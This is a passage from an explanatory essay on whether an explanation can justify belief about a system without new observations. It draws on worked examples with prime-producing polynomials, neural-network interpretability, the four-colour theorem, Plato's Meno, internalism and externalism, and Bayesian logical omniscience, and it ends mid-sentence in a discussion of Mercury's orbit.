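# Can an Explanation Justify a Belief About a System Without New Observations of It?

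## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of belief. In most of its examples of justified confidence, someone looks, measures or runs a test and becomes surer of a conclusion. But people also become surer after hearing an explanation. When a teacher shows why a formula works, for example, the class trusts it for numbers that no one has tried. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation can justify this added confidence and, if it can, what about the explanation justifies it. The question has also become practical for artificial intelligence researchers, who can inspect every number inside a neural network and still be unable to tell why it behaves as it does.

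### Two programs

Two short computer programs each accept a whole number n from 0 upwards. The remainder program prints the remainder when n² + n is divided by 2. The prime program prints "prime" if n² + n + 41 has no divisors besides 1 and itself, and "not prime" otherwise. Someone runs both programs for every n from 0 to 39. The remainder program prints 0 each time, and the prime program prints "prime" each time, for the values 41, 43, 47, 53 and so on up to 1601. Heffernan, Lord and MacHale (2024), in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, trace this run of primes to a letter from Leonhard Euler to Johann Bernoulli III, in which Euler called it remarkable.

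The two programs' records don't distinguish them, but algebra does, without a forty-first run of either program. The expression n² + n equals n × (n + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers. One of them must be even, so the product is even and the remainder is 0 for every n. The prime program fails on its next input, n = 40, because n² + n is then 40 × 41, and adding another 41 makes 41 × 41, or 1681, which is not prime. It fails again at 41, where the value is 41 × 43, and at every later multiple of 41, because 41 then divides each term of the sum.

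A listener who has seen the forty results and then follows the algebra will become more confident that the remainder program always prints 0 and that the prime program fails at 40. The question is whether someone can be justified in becoming more confident in a conclusion about a system when nobody has made a new observation of it.

The answer would clearly be yes if the explanation included a new observation. Someone who had seen only the printouts would learn a new fact about each program from the algebra, which shows the formula it computes. Reading the code therefore has to count as an observation, which the reader makes once. A listener who cannot follow the algebra and trusts the explainer also learns something new, which is what the explainer believes. The hard case is a listener who already has the code and can follow each step but has not seen what follows from it.

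### What the words mean

A system is anything whose behaviour people form beliefs about, such as a program, a neural network, a planet's orbit or an urn of coloured balls. An observation is a run, a measurement or an inspection of the system. A description is a complete specification from which the system's behaviour follows. For the two programs, the description is the code, assuming the computer does not break down. An explanation is an account of why the system behaves as it does. People offer both true and false accounts, and a listener cannot always tell them apart.

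Someone can have a description of something without knowing everything that follows from it. The formula n² + n + 41 is short, and anyone can compute its value for any n, but Heffernan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether it yields infinitely many primes. It does yield infinitely many composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), because its value is divisible by 41 whenever n is a multiple of 41. The formula in some sense already contains both answers, but mathematicians have worked out only one of them.

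Confidence comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the usual term for them, credences, and by convention they run from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. A credence has justification when the person who holds it has good enough reasons for it. (Having good reasons and holding the belief because of them are different achievements, and an explanation might help with one and leave the other as it was.)

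"Evidence" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) starts from the role evidence plays, which is that it can make a difference to what a person is justified in believing. Philosophers have identified it with very different things, including immediate sense experience, everything a person knows, and a person's current mental states. The entry treats "reason to believe" as nearly a synonym, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* add that "evidence" may sound more empirical, so that an argument from pure thought is more naturally called a reason. For example, the fact that one of two consecutive numbers is even is a reason to expect 0 from the remainder program, but many people would hesitate to call it evidence. This report therefore uses "reason" as the broader word, covering steps in an argument as well as facts that someone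 has found out about the world.

This report relies on the distinction between deduction and induction. In a deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, as in the argument about consecutive numbers. In an induction, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, typically by extending what was found in checked instances to unchecked ones. Inferring "always 0" from forty zeros and "always prime" from forty primes are both inductions, but only the first conclusion is true. People can still make mistakes when they reason deductively. The same notes describe someone who has a genuine mathematical proof and correctly recognises it as one. Expert mathematicians then tell this person that the proof contains a subtle flaw. Arguably the person should now stop believing the conclusion, even though the proof is sound.

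### Neural networks, whose descriptions nobody can read

A neural network is a program that takes a list of numbers as input, which may represent the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple fixed rule to each sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same, until the last layer produces the output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training procedure typically starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to improve the outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

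The weights and the plan of the layers describe the network completely, in the same sense that the code describes the two programs. Anyone who has them can work out the output for any particular input, given enough arithmetic. General facts are harder to work out, such as how often the network is right across all the inputs it might meet, or whether some rare input makes it do something dangerous. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He can generate mathematics problems at random, give them to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 and find that it solves a large share of them, but he cannot predict that share by analysing how the model works. To him the model is "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

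Christiano can sample, which means drawing inputs at random, running the system on each, and using the average result as an estimate for all inputs. This is induction, and usually good induction, because a random sample is likely to resemble the whole. (The forty values of n above were the first forty, not a random sample.) ARC wants an alternative that it calls a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the average from the structure of the network. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a sampler infers only that some reason for the behaviour exists, whereas a mechanistic estimate requires finding the reason.

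In an example from the same post, a crude analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0 and reveals nothing else about its structure. Someone then runs the network on a hundred random inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler will estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should count those hundred 1s but keep its estimate of 0 for the untested inputs, because it has no structural reason to think they resemble the tested ones. If the inputs are strings of twenty binary digits, there are about a million of them, and the mechanistic estimate is roughly 0.0001. Most people would prefer the sampler's estimate, and they would be right to if a hundred random runs were all they had. But the mechanistic approach distinguishes what someone has derived from the description from what they have only extrapolated, and the question about explanation needs that distinction.

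Mechanistic interpretability is the wider field that tries to find out how networks produce their behaviour. Its practitioners divide a network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test those hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues count people as understanding a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. They mention a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they could inspect the weights all along.

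Testing a hypothesis about a component of a network generally means running the network again, often with some part of it altered, and every such run is a new observation. Much of an interpretability researcher's added confidence may therefore come from experiment, with the explanation organising the results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* offers a cleaner case. It estimates the average output of one simple type of network, with random, untrained weights, "without running the model even once". For sufficiently wide networks, it reports more accurate estimates than sampling gives. ARC's notion of explanation is odd from a philosopher's point of view, since ARC expects that an explanation of a trained network could be as long as the network, just as unreadable to a human, and used only by an algorithm. Still, the work shows that the question applies beyond toy programs.

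### Three answers

One answer is that an explanation never adds justification. This answer fits naturally with evidentialism, the view that a person's evidence settles what that person is justified in believing. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) holds that the justified attitude is the one that fits the evidence. A person who looks at a green lawn in daylight should believe that something green is there. Nobody has evidence that favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so everyone should suspend judgment about that. On this view, two people with the same evidence are justified in believing the same things. Suppose two people have both read the remainder program, but only one has noticed that n × (n + 1) is always even. If their evidence is the same, so is their justification, and the algebra has only raised one person's confidence to a level that both were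 already entitled to. This view is more reasonable than it first sounds, because it gives a straightforward ground for distrusting a smooth story about a system that gives its audience no new facts.

The weak point is the assumption that the two readers have the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that challenges it. People once took the fact that living things are well adapted to their surroundings as strong support for a divine designer. That support plausibly weakened as soon as Darwin's rival hypothesis was available, even before anyone had grounds to prefer it. An evidentialist who agrees has to count the hypotheses a scientist is aware of as part of the scientist's evidence. But if awareness of a hypothesis counts, it is hard to see why awareness of a consequence should not. If it does, the two readers of the program have different evidence.

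Another answer accepts that explanation can add justification, but only by revealing consequences of what the listener already had. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned to draw up truth tables, which list every combination of true and false for the parts of a formula. The student must work out whether a formula with four such combinations is true in all of them. It is, so it is a truth of logic, and standard Bayesian theory, which holds that rational credences obey the laws of probability, requires a credence of 1 in it from the outset. This requirement is part of logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and never missing a consequence. Pettigrew thinks the student is clearly not irrational to start out less than certain and grow more confident as each row comes out true, though no new data about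 the world arrive. Some philosophers keep omniscience at least as an ideal, and Pettigrew keeps it for agents without limits on computation or memory. His verdict on the student seems right as a description of what ordinary people may reasonably do, and the listener who follows the algebra about the remainder program is in much the same position.

If only the consequences matter, it makes no difference whether the argument that reveals them is also a good explanation. In the prime program, for example, multiplying 41 by 41 shows that the program fails at 40 but does not explain the forty successes before it. Explaining those takes much harder mathematics. Heffernan and colleagues cite a result from algebraic number theory that, with a number q in place of 41 in the formula, the values for n from 0 to q − 2 are all prime only when q is 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 or 41. A listener does not need that mathematics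 to be certain, with full justification, that the program does not always print "prime".

The remaining answer is that explanatoriness, the property a hypothesis has when it would, if true, explain the data, is itself a reason to believe the hypothesis. Lange (2023) holds in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that the explanatory quality of a hypothesis is sometimes a reason to give it more credence than it would otherwise get. Lange's historical example is Darwin, who thought that a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of facts as well as natural selection did. When critics called this an unsafe way to argue, Darwin replied that people judge the common events of life in the same way, and that until lately the earth's rotation had been "supported by hardly any direct evidence". Philosophers call this method inference to the best explanation.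 Roche and Sober, among the most direct of its prominent critics, argue in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* that once a person knows the data and has worked out how probable the data make a hypothesis, learning that the hypothesis would explain the data should not change their confidence in it. They do grant that someone who knows a fact, and then learns that the fact logically implies a hypothesis, should become more confident of the hypothesis, as Pettigrew's student does.

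Lange claims only that explanatory quality counts for something in deciding whether to accept a hypothesis, and that other considerations can outweigh it. So the forty primes don't undermine Darwin's way of arguing, even though "The formula always yields primes" would account for every one of them and is false.

Whether explanatoriness counts makes little difference for the remainder program, because one line of algebra both shows the consequence and explains the record. It matters a great deal when a listener cannot derive a system's behaviour from its description and has only a hypothesis that would explain the data if true, as is often the case for people who study large neural networks.

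## What a listener gains from an explanation

Someone who explains why the remainder program always prints 0 can help a listener in several ways. They can report what the code computes, which gives the listener a second-hand observation of the system. They can offer testimony by saying that they have worked through it and the answer is always 0. Or they can give a derivation by going through the algebra step by step. A listener who already has the code can follow the derivation without learning any new fact about the program.

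Philosophers often use "testimony" more broadly. Richard Fumerton, in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony*, applies it to any genuine assertion one person makes to another, which would include the report about the code. The narrower use here separates facts about a system from someone's verdict on what they imply.

Most real explanations combine reports of experiments, reasoning, and assurances. A researcher explaining how a neural network does clock arithmetic may report what happened when she altered one of its components, work through the trigonometry that leads from the weights to the answers, and add that she has looked at the remaining components and they don't matter. A listener who is convinced may not know which of these convinced them.

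### A test for telling them apart

A listener's added confidence rests on the derivation if it would survive learning that the explainer's statements are no more likely to be true than guesses, provided she can still check every step. Confidence in the algebra would survive, because she can multiply out n × (n + 1) herself and get n² + n. Confidence based on the explainer's assurance would not, because it depended entirely on the explainer's judgement. Confidence in the report about the code would also be lost. Checking the algebra cannot show her what is in the file, so to recover that confidence she would have to open the file, which would be a new observation of the system.

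If we change the test so that the explainer copies code accurately but is very bad at algebra, the listener can still rely on the report of the code but should ignore the assurance about the algebra.

The test also distinguishes between more familiar cases. A student who has checked a short textbook proof line by line loses no justification for believing the result on learning that the proof's author was a fraud, even though the student would never have found the proof alone. Fumerton remarks that any plausible epistemology must distinguish a belief's origin from its justification, and the fraud is only the origin of the student's belief. By contrast, a patient who believes a diagnosis only because a specialist gave it loses nearly all justification on learning that the specialist never trained.

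The test works less well for inductive arguments. Someone could argue that the prime program always prints "prime" by taking a listener through the values for n from 0 to 39, and she could correctly confirm each one for herself. But if the explainer stopped at 39 because he knew that the formula fails at 40, the forty successes are much weaker evidence than they seem, and rechecking them would not reveal this. Leaving things out cannot make a valid deduction invalid, but it can make an induction misleading, so a listener to an induction depends on the explainer's honesty even after checking everything she was shown.

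### When an argument makes authority irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses probability theory to argue for ignoring who the speaker is once the listener has the full argument. His character Arthur assigns a probability of 90% to a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist, and 10% to an equally surprising claim from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. This is sensible while Arthur knows only who is speaking. But suppose both speakers then present equally good technical cases in full, and Arthur knows enough to judge them. The geologist's claim now has at best a minor advantage. If Arthur knows only who the speakers are, however, he can still learn a lot from their arguments.

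One fact screens off another from a hypothesis when someone who knows the first fact learns nothing more about the hypothesis from the second. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and gives the pavement a 90% chance of being slippery while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they know the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, and hearing that it is also night should not change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks truth is linked to expert opinion through arguments in a similar way. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts believe it because they have met those arguments. On this view, someone who already knows the argument learns nothing more about the claim's truth from the expert's belief, so P(truth | argument,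 expert) = P(truth | argument), where the vertical bar means "given".

Yudkowsky does not claim that this equation holds exactly in practice. A listener who cannot follow a technical argument hears only "impressive noises" and has to rely on the speaker's credentials. A good authority is also more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging how strong a step is may take decades of experience. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it legitimate to believe a statement about probability slightly more when it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than when it comes from himself. But he also says that "algebra trumps authority", which is why he could find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

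A commenter on the post, Robin, objected that few fields ever offer full technical cases to an audience able to judge them, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what persuaded them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually defer too much to authority. A much later commenter worried about the opposite, that popular cranks win debates because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments, and that a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument. The two worries seem right about different listeners.

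A listener who checks an explanation may still depend on the explainer's competence, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proofs by a competent author contain a flaw, and that a listener who reads them catches three in four of the flawed proofs and never rejects a sound one. She will pass 80 sound proofs and 5 flawed ones, so a proof she has passed still has about a 6% chance of being flawed. If a poor author has 80 flawed proofs in every 100, the same listener, checking just as carefully, will pass 20 sound proofs and 20 flawed ones, and the chance of a flaw is 50%. The author's competence would make no difference only if she caught every flaw, because the chance would then be zero for both authors. Otherwise, any confidence she would lose on learning that a supposedly competent author was poor had rested on the author's testimony, even though she had read every line.

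This part is tiny for a derivation as short as the one about neighbouring numbers. It grows as arguments get longer, and some arguments are too long for anyone to check.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, 124 years after Francis Guthrie raised the question. They argued that the theorem was true for every map if 1,834 particular cases all passed a certain check, and they had a computer do the checking. They wrote that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted, and that it dismayed some of their colleagues.

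*The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a computer scientist's blog post, recalls the talk Haken gave at Yale soon afterwards on the history of the problem, earlier attempts on it and the new proof. An audience at such a talk can follow how the infinitely many maps are reduced to a finite list, but not the check of that list, which the post describes as beyond any human. Under the test, much of the audience's new confidence therefore rests on testimony. So does much of Appel and Haken's, since they could not have checked every case by hand if they had found that their computer was unreliable.

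In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had changed. Philosophers had generally taken mathematical knowledge to be a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning alone. Tymoczko thought that knowledge of the four-colour theorem also rests on an empirical claim about equipment, namely that carefully written programs reliably print true results. In his view, Appel and Haken had filled a gap in the proof with the result of an experiment.

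Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she proved a needed result yesterday. She does not stop to test her memory, and her proof does not gain an extra premise about how reliable it is. Duede and Davey set out and defend Burge's argument in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. On this view, memory is a resource for reasoning, and people are entitled to rely on such resources unless they have grounds for doubt. A computer that goes through the cases as its programmers would, only faster, is another such resource, so Appel and Haken could know their theorem a priori. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge was also among the first to argue that people have a basic warrant for relying on what others tell them, and he later extended this work to computer-aided mathematics.

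Fumerton describes the traditional alternative to Burge's view of testimony. On this alternative, when someone believes a claim because Jones made it, the full reasoning has two premises: that Jones made the claim under certain conditions, and that people who make such claims under such conditions are usually right. Anyone with no reason to believe the second premise is mistaken in trusting Jones. Tymoczko in effect applied this analysis to a machine.

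Burge and Tymoczko could agree that Appel and Haken were justified in believing the theorem, and that they would have lost this justification if they had learned that the computer had malfunctioned. They disagree about whether someone needs evidence that a source is reliable before trusting it, or only needs to have no evidence that it is unreliable. If Burge is right, a belief can be a priori and still fail the test with the unreliable explainer, because the test measures dependence on a source, and a source can be part of someone's reasoning. Another early defender, Swart (1980), argued that it is reasonable to count all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. But this makes "a priori" a label for the truths, and does not settle what reason a particular person has for believing one.

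Burge's comparison seems to work best where people understand what the machine does. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case their program was examining and how. Duede and Davey contrast this with a hypothetical neural network that learns from examples which graphs can be coloured with four colours (a graph here is a diagram of points and connecting lines that represents a map). If the network made no mistakes on new examples and then approved all 1,834 cases, mathematicians would have only strong inductive support for the theorem, because nobody could say how the network had evaluated any of them. Duede and Davey think an opaque system can still lead to a priori knowledge if it writes out a proof in small formal steps and a separate program, which people do understand, checks each one. The system can then be unreliable, because mathematicians rely on the checker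 instead. By 2005, mathematicians had used such a checker to verify a complete proof of the four-colour theorem.

### The objection that the listener had the justification already

Testimony and second-hand observations clearly add to a listener's evidence. The derivation is harder to defend, because the listener who benefits from it already had the description.

1. What a person is justified in believing, and how firmly, depends only on that person's evidence.
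2. Evidence that entails a conclusion justifies full confidence in it.
3. The listener had the description before hearing the explanation, and the description entails the conclusion.
4. A derivation adds nothing to the evidence, because it only draws out what the description already entails.

It follows that the listener was just as justified before the explanation as after it.

Premise 1 is the evidentialism of Feldman and Conee, and someone could resist premise 4 by counting awareness of a consequence as evidence. Premise 2 has the strangest results. The four-colour theorem follows from what maps and colours are, together with ordinary mathematics. If understanding these things were enough, Guthrie would have been entitled to be certain of the theorem in 1852, when neither he nor any mathematician he could have asked had any idea how to prove it. Similarly, nobody knows whether the formula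 n² + n + 41 yields infinitely many primes, yet anyone who can read it might be entitled to certainty about the answer.

An objector can still point to easy cases. A reader of the remainder program who knows school algebra did have everything she needed, and it sounds odd to deny that she had good reason to expect 0 every time. The usual answer grants this but distinguishes two kinds of justification, a distinction that goes back at least to Roderick Firth in 1978. A person has propositional justification for a conclusion when they have good reasons for it, whether or not they believe it on the basis of those reasons. They have doxastic justification when they believe it because of those reasons. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010), illustrates the distinction with two jurors who have both listened carefully to the evidence against a guilty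 man. One bases her belief in his guilt on the evidence, and the other bases it on his suspicious looks. Both have good reasons to believe he is guilty, but only the first knows that he is.

The same distinction applies to degrees of confidence. Suppose a reader of the remainder program has not noticed the factorisation and is 95% confident that the program always prints 0, because she has seen it print forty zeros. If she became nearly certain on a whim, her confidence would be unjustified, even though the code in front of her supports near certainty. After following the algebra, she can be nearly certain and justified. The objection is therefore correct about propositional justification, at least in easy cases, but wrong if it means that the listener gains no justification of any kind.

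Turri's example of the jurors suggests that the listener's gain is more than psychological, because knowledge requires doxastic justification, and it matters in a courtroom whether a juror knows or has guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Transmission of Justification and Warrant* describes a related use of the distinction in debates about contested arguments such as G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which starts from the fact that he has hands. Many philosophers think that such an argument gives nobody a new reason to believe its conclusion. It might still improve someone's position by letting them base that belief on reasons they already had.

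Turri's main aim is to show that the usual account of doxastic justification is too simple. Many philosophers have held that a belief is justified if the believer has a good reason for it and bases the belief on that reason. Turri imagines a juror who knows that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. She concludes that he is guilty because she reads in her tea leaves that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Her belief is based on good reasons but is still unjustified. In another case, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. One uses ordinary logic, but the other uses a rule that allows him to infer any claim from any two others, so his belief is unjustified even though it follows from what he knows.

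Listeners can go wrong in the same way. Someone who hears that n² + n equals n × (n + 1) might conclude that it is even because all products are even. The conclusion is true and rests on the right fact, but the inference is bad because some products, such as 3 × 5, are odd. An explanation can give a listener the facts needed for a justified belief, but the listener has to reason from them competently.

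Turri proposes to reverse the usual order and explain propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification. On his account, a person has propositional justification for a claim because they currently have some means of coming to believe it with doxastic justification. A reader who knows school algebra has the means to find the factorisation, so she had propositional justification all along. But few people could find the proof of the result about which numbers can replace 41 in the prime program's formula. On this account, a listener who knows the formula but could not have found the proof has no propositional justification for the result until someone takes her through the argument. The explanation then adds both kinds of justification, so the objection fails on its own terms.

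Deciding how much ability to credit a listener with takes judgement. Turri suggests measuring people against a normal competent adult when their abilities fall short of that standard, and against their own usual performance when they are exceptional. His brilliant logician Cedric is already justified in believing a theorem that he could easily prove, although most people could not prove it. Turri also denies that being able to reach a justified belief is always enough to be justified in it already. A logic student who knows the rules but has not yet proved De Morgan's law (that "not both" is equivalent to "one or the other is false") could prove it, reflect on having done so, and then justifiably believe that he has proved it. Before he starts, nothing justifies him in believing that he has. *The priority of propositional justification* (Demircioglu 2019) disputes Turri's reversal of the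 usual order. The reply to the objection in the easy cases does not depend on who is right, since both sides accept that having a reason is different from using it.

### The boy in the *Meno*

The oldest well-known case of this kind is in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates questions an enslaved boy about geometry. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be, and the boy answers that they would clearly be double. Socrates draws a square with four-foot sides, and the boy sees that it contains four copies of the original, so its area is sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy next tries three feet, which gives nine, and then says that he does not know the answer.

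Socrates and Meno agree that the boy is better off, because he no longer thinks he knows. So far he has gained justified doubt. An explanation can help someone by lowering their confidence, as the algebra does for someone who thought the prime program would never fail.

Socrates goes back to the large square made of four small ones and draws a diagonal across each small square, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. He asks how big it is, but the boy doesn't understand, so Socrates takes him through the steps. Each diagonal cuts a small square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted square has twice the original area, or eight square feet. The side the boy was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

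Socrates says he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions. That is hard to accept in full, since he chose which lines to draw, and the boy would probably never have thought of the diagonal. But the test with the unreliable explainer partly supports him. If the boy had known Socrates to be a habitual liar, he could still have counted the halves and compared four with two. He needed to trust Socrates only for the fact that experts call the line a diagonal. The boy was probably not just agreeing to please an important visitor, because he gave two wrong answers and twice admitted he was lost. The result also does not depend on measuring the drawing, because a rough sketch in sand would serve as well as an exact one.

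Plato's explanation is that the boy was remembering. Nobody had taught him geometry in this life, so his soul must have had these opinions before he was born. This is close to the objection that the listener already had the justification, except that Plato thinks the boy literally had the opinions earlier. The modern distinction accounts for the same facts without a previous life. The boy had the concepts and abilities from which the answer follows, so in a sense he had good reason to believe it, even though he did not believe it and had confidently believed something incompatible with it a minute earlier.

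At the end of the lesson, Socrates credits the boy with only true opinions, which have just been stirred up in him "like a dream". The boy will understand the answer as exactly as anyone does only after someone has asked him the same questions repeatedly and in various forms. Later in the dialogue, Socrates compares true opinions to works of art that run away unless they are tied down, and he says that reasoning about causes ties them down. Following a derivation once may therefore give a listener less than it seems to. If the boy forgot why doubling the area doesn't mean doubling the side, the next confident person who told him it does could talk him out of his answer.

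### Whether an unseen reason already justifies

How much justification the boy had before the lesson depends on what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends on something internal to the thinker. Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, distinguishes two versions of this view. Mentalism says that justification depends on factors within the thinker, while accessibilism, or access internalism, says that justification must be accessible to the thinker. A mentalist could say that the boy's existing beliefs and abilities already justified the right answer, or that he still lacked a further mental factor, the moment of noticing. If access means actual awareness, an access internalist would say that the questioning produced the boy's justification, because a reason he has not seen does not yet justify anything for him. If access means only that he could have become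 aware of the reason by reflection, the answer depends on how much reflection is allowed, and the boy needed a lot of help with his.

Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts the thinker is unaware of, and the best-known externalist theory makes it depend on reliability. Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, which Turri quotes, has a counterpart to propositional justification. A person is justified in advance in believing something if a reliable way of forming beliefs is available to them and applying it to their present state of mind would lead them to a justified belief in it. On this theory, an explanation helps by moving the listener to a more reliable method. Reasoning that "it happened forty times, so it always will" gave a true conclusion for one of the two programs and a false one for the other, while carefully following a valid derivation from the code gives true conclusions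 for both.

The two theories agree that most listeners are better off for following the algebra. They disagree about someone who can reliably sense which formulas always give even numbers, but doesn't know where these hunches come from or that they are reliable. A pure reliabilist would say that this person is already justified, and that a derivation adds little beyond some extra reliability. An access internalist would say that the hunches justify nothing until the person has a reason to trust them or sees why the formula works. Anyone who thinks the derivation gives this person something important, even if it doesn't make their answers more accurate, has some sympathy with internalism.

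Fumerton defends an especially demanding form of internalism. In *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (2015), he says that ideal justification for believing P on the basis of E requires a person to be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable, with entailment as the upper limit of making probable. One of his examples is an astrologer who predicts people's lives from the positions of the planets without any reason to think the two are connected. Fumerton admits that this example is weaker than it looks, because the astrologer is probably relying on an unstated premise about how planets and human affairs go together, and the fault may lie in that premise. But he thinks his requirement holds even for deductions. If E entails C and someone infers C from E without "seeing" the connection, they do not know C by inference. This requirement gives explanation a large role,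 because a derivation is supposed to show the listener that connection.

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a problem for the requirement. A tortoise accepts two claims from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other, because it does not accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant this as a further premise, C. The tortoise agrees, but points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z unless it also granted a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later Achilles has written down about a thousand premises, and the tortoise expects several million more, because the same objection applies after each addition.

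Fumerton requires a justified belief that E makes P probable before someone can infer P from E. But that belief looks like another premise, so they would seem to need a further belief about what it and E together make probable, and so on without end. Huemer, in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification* (2002), argues that the requirement leads to scepticism about all inference and proposes a weaker one, that E must in fact make P probable. This stops the regress, but meeting the weaker requirement is not enough to make a belief justified. The man who infers any claim from any two others meets it when he concludes that the Spurs will win, because his premises do entail that conclusion.

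An internalist can reply that a listener can see a connection without adopting a premise about it. Fumerton favours a theory on which some beliefs need no inference because the person is directly aware of the fact that makes them true, and necessary truths are among the usual candidates. If a listener can be directly aware that one even factor makes a product even, she doesn't need to infer it, and the regress does not start. Turri's account suggests another reply, that the listener needs the competence to draw the conclusion from the premises, and a competence is not a claim she could write down and then doubt.

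Either reply explains why a derivation is different from a new premise. An explainer can use the algebra to put the listener in a position to infer that the output is always 0, but she has to make the inference herself. If the algebra only gave her another premise, "if this is the code, the output is always 0", she would still have that inference to make. Carroll's tortoise accepts a thousand premises of this form and believes Z no more than it did at the start.

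A listener can probably be aware of only a step or two in this direct way. By the end of a fifty-step derivation, she no longer has the first steps in mind and relies on remembering that she found them sound. Burge's mathematician does the same when she uses yesterday's result. So even someone who has checked everything herself is partly trusting a source, her own earlier work.

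## How probabilities change when a consequence is discovered

A listener who follows a short algebraic derivation can end up nearly certain of its conclusion. Most explanations in science leave more doubt, so she needs to know how much her confidence should change. Bayesian theory is the usual tool for working this out, but in its standard version a derivation should not change her confidence at all.

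### Why the standard theory leaves nothing to learn

Bayesians write P(H) for someone's credence in a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for their credence in H given evidence E. P(H | E) equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). Someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt P(H | E) as their new credence in H. Philosophers call this rule conditionalisation.

Let T be a logical or mathematical truth, such as the statement that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Under logical omniscience, P(T) = 1. Adding a certainty to a claim does not change the claim's probability, so P(H and E and T) = P(H and E) and P(E and T) = P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second gives P(H | E and T) = P(H | E), so T does not change the probability of H for someone who already has the evidence E.

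*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how hard the rules of probability are for people to follow. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian is never less confident of a claim than of a statement that implies it, and so must be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

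The best-known argument for accepting such a demand uses bets. If Ann's credence in T is only 0.9, she should be willing to sell for 95 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if T is true. The ticket has to pay, so she is certain to lose five cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone's own credences recommend but that together lose money in every possible case, and many Bayesians take exposure to one as a sign of irrationality. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, the philosopher Ellery Eells thought this standard of rationality implausibly strong, because a bookmaker can exploit anyone who has missed a logical fact that the bookmaker knows.

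Even the best scientists fall far short of logical omniscience, or knowing everything that follows from a theory, though a Bayesian can defend it as an ideal that real people do not reach. Copernicus showed that a sun-centred system could explain the apparent backward motion of the planets some eighteen centuries after Aristarchus proposed such a system. An ideal that treats Copernicus's work as correcting a lapse does not help much in judging how confident that work should have made anyone.

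### Mercury's orbit

Mercury orbits the sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the sun drifts slowly forwards. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets explains most of this drift. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that some of it remained unexplained, and later astronomers put the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) a century. In 1915 Einstein derived this amount from his general theory of relativity.

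According to a book passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence*, most physicists think that this derivation confirmed the theory substantially, perhaps more than Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 did, although those were new. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian theory has trouble agreeing. By Bayes' theorem,

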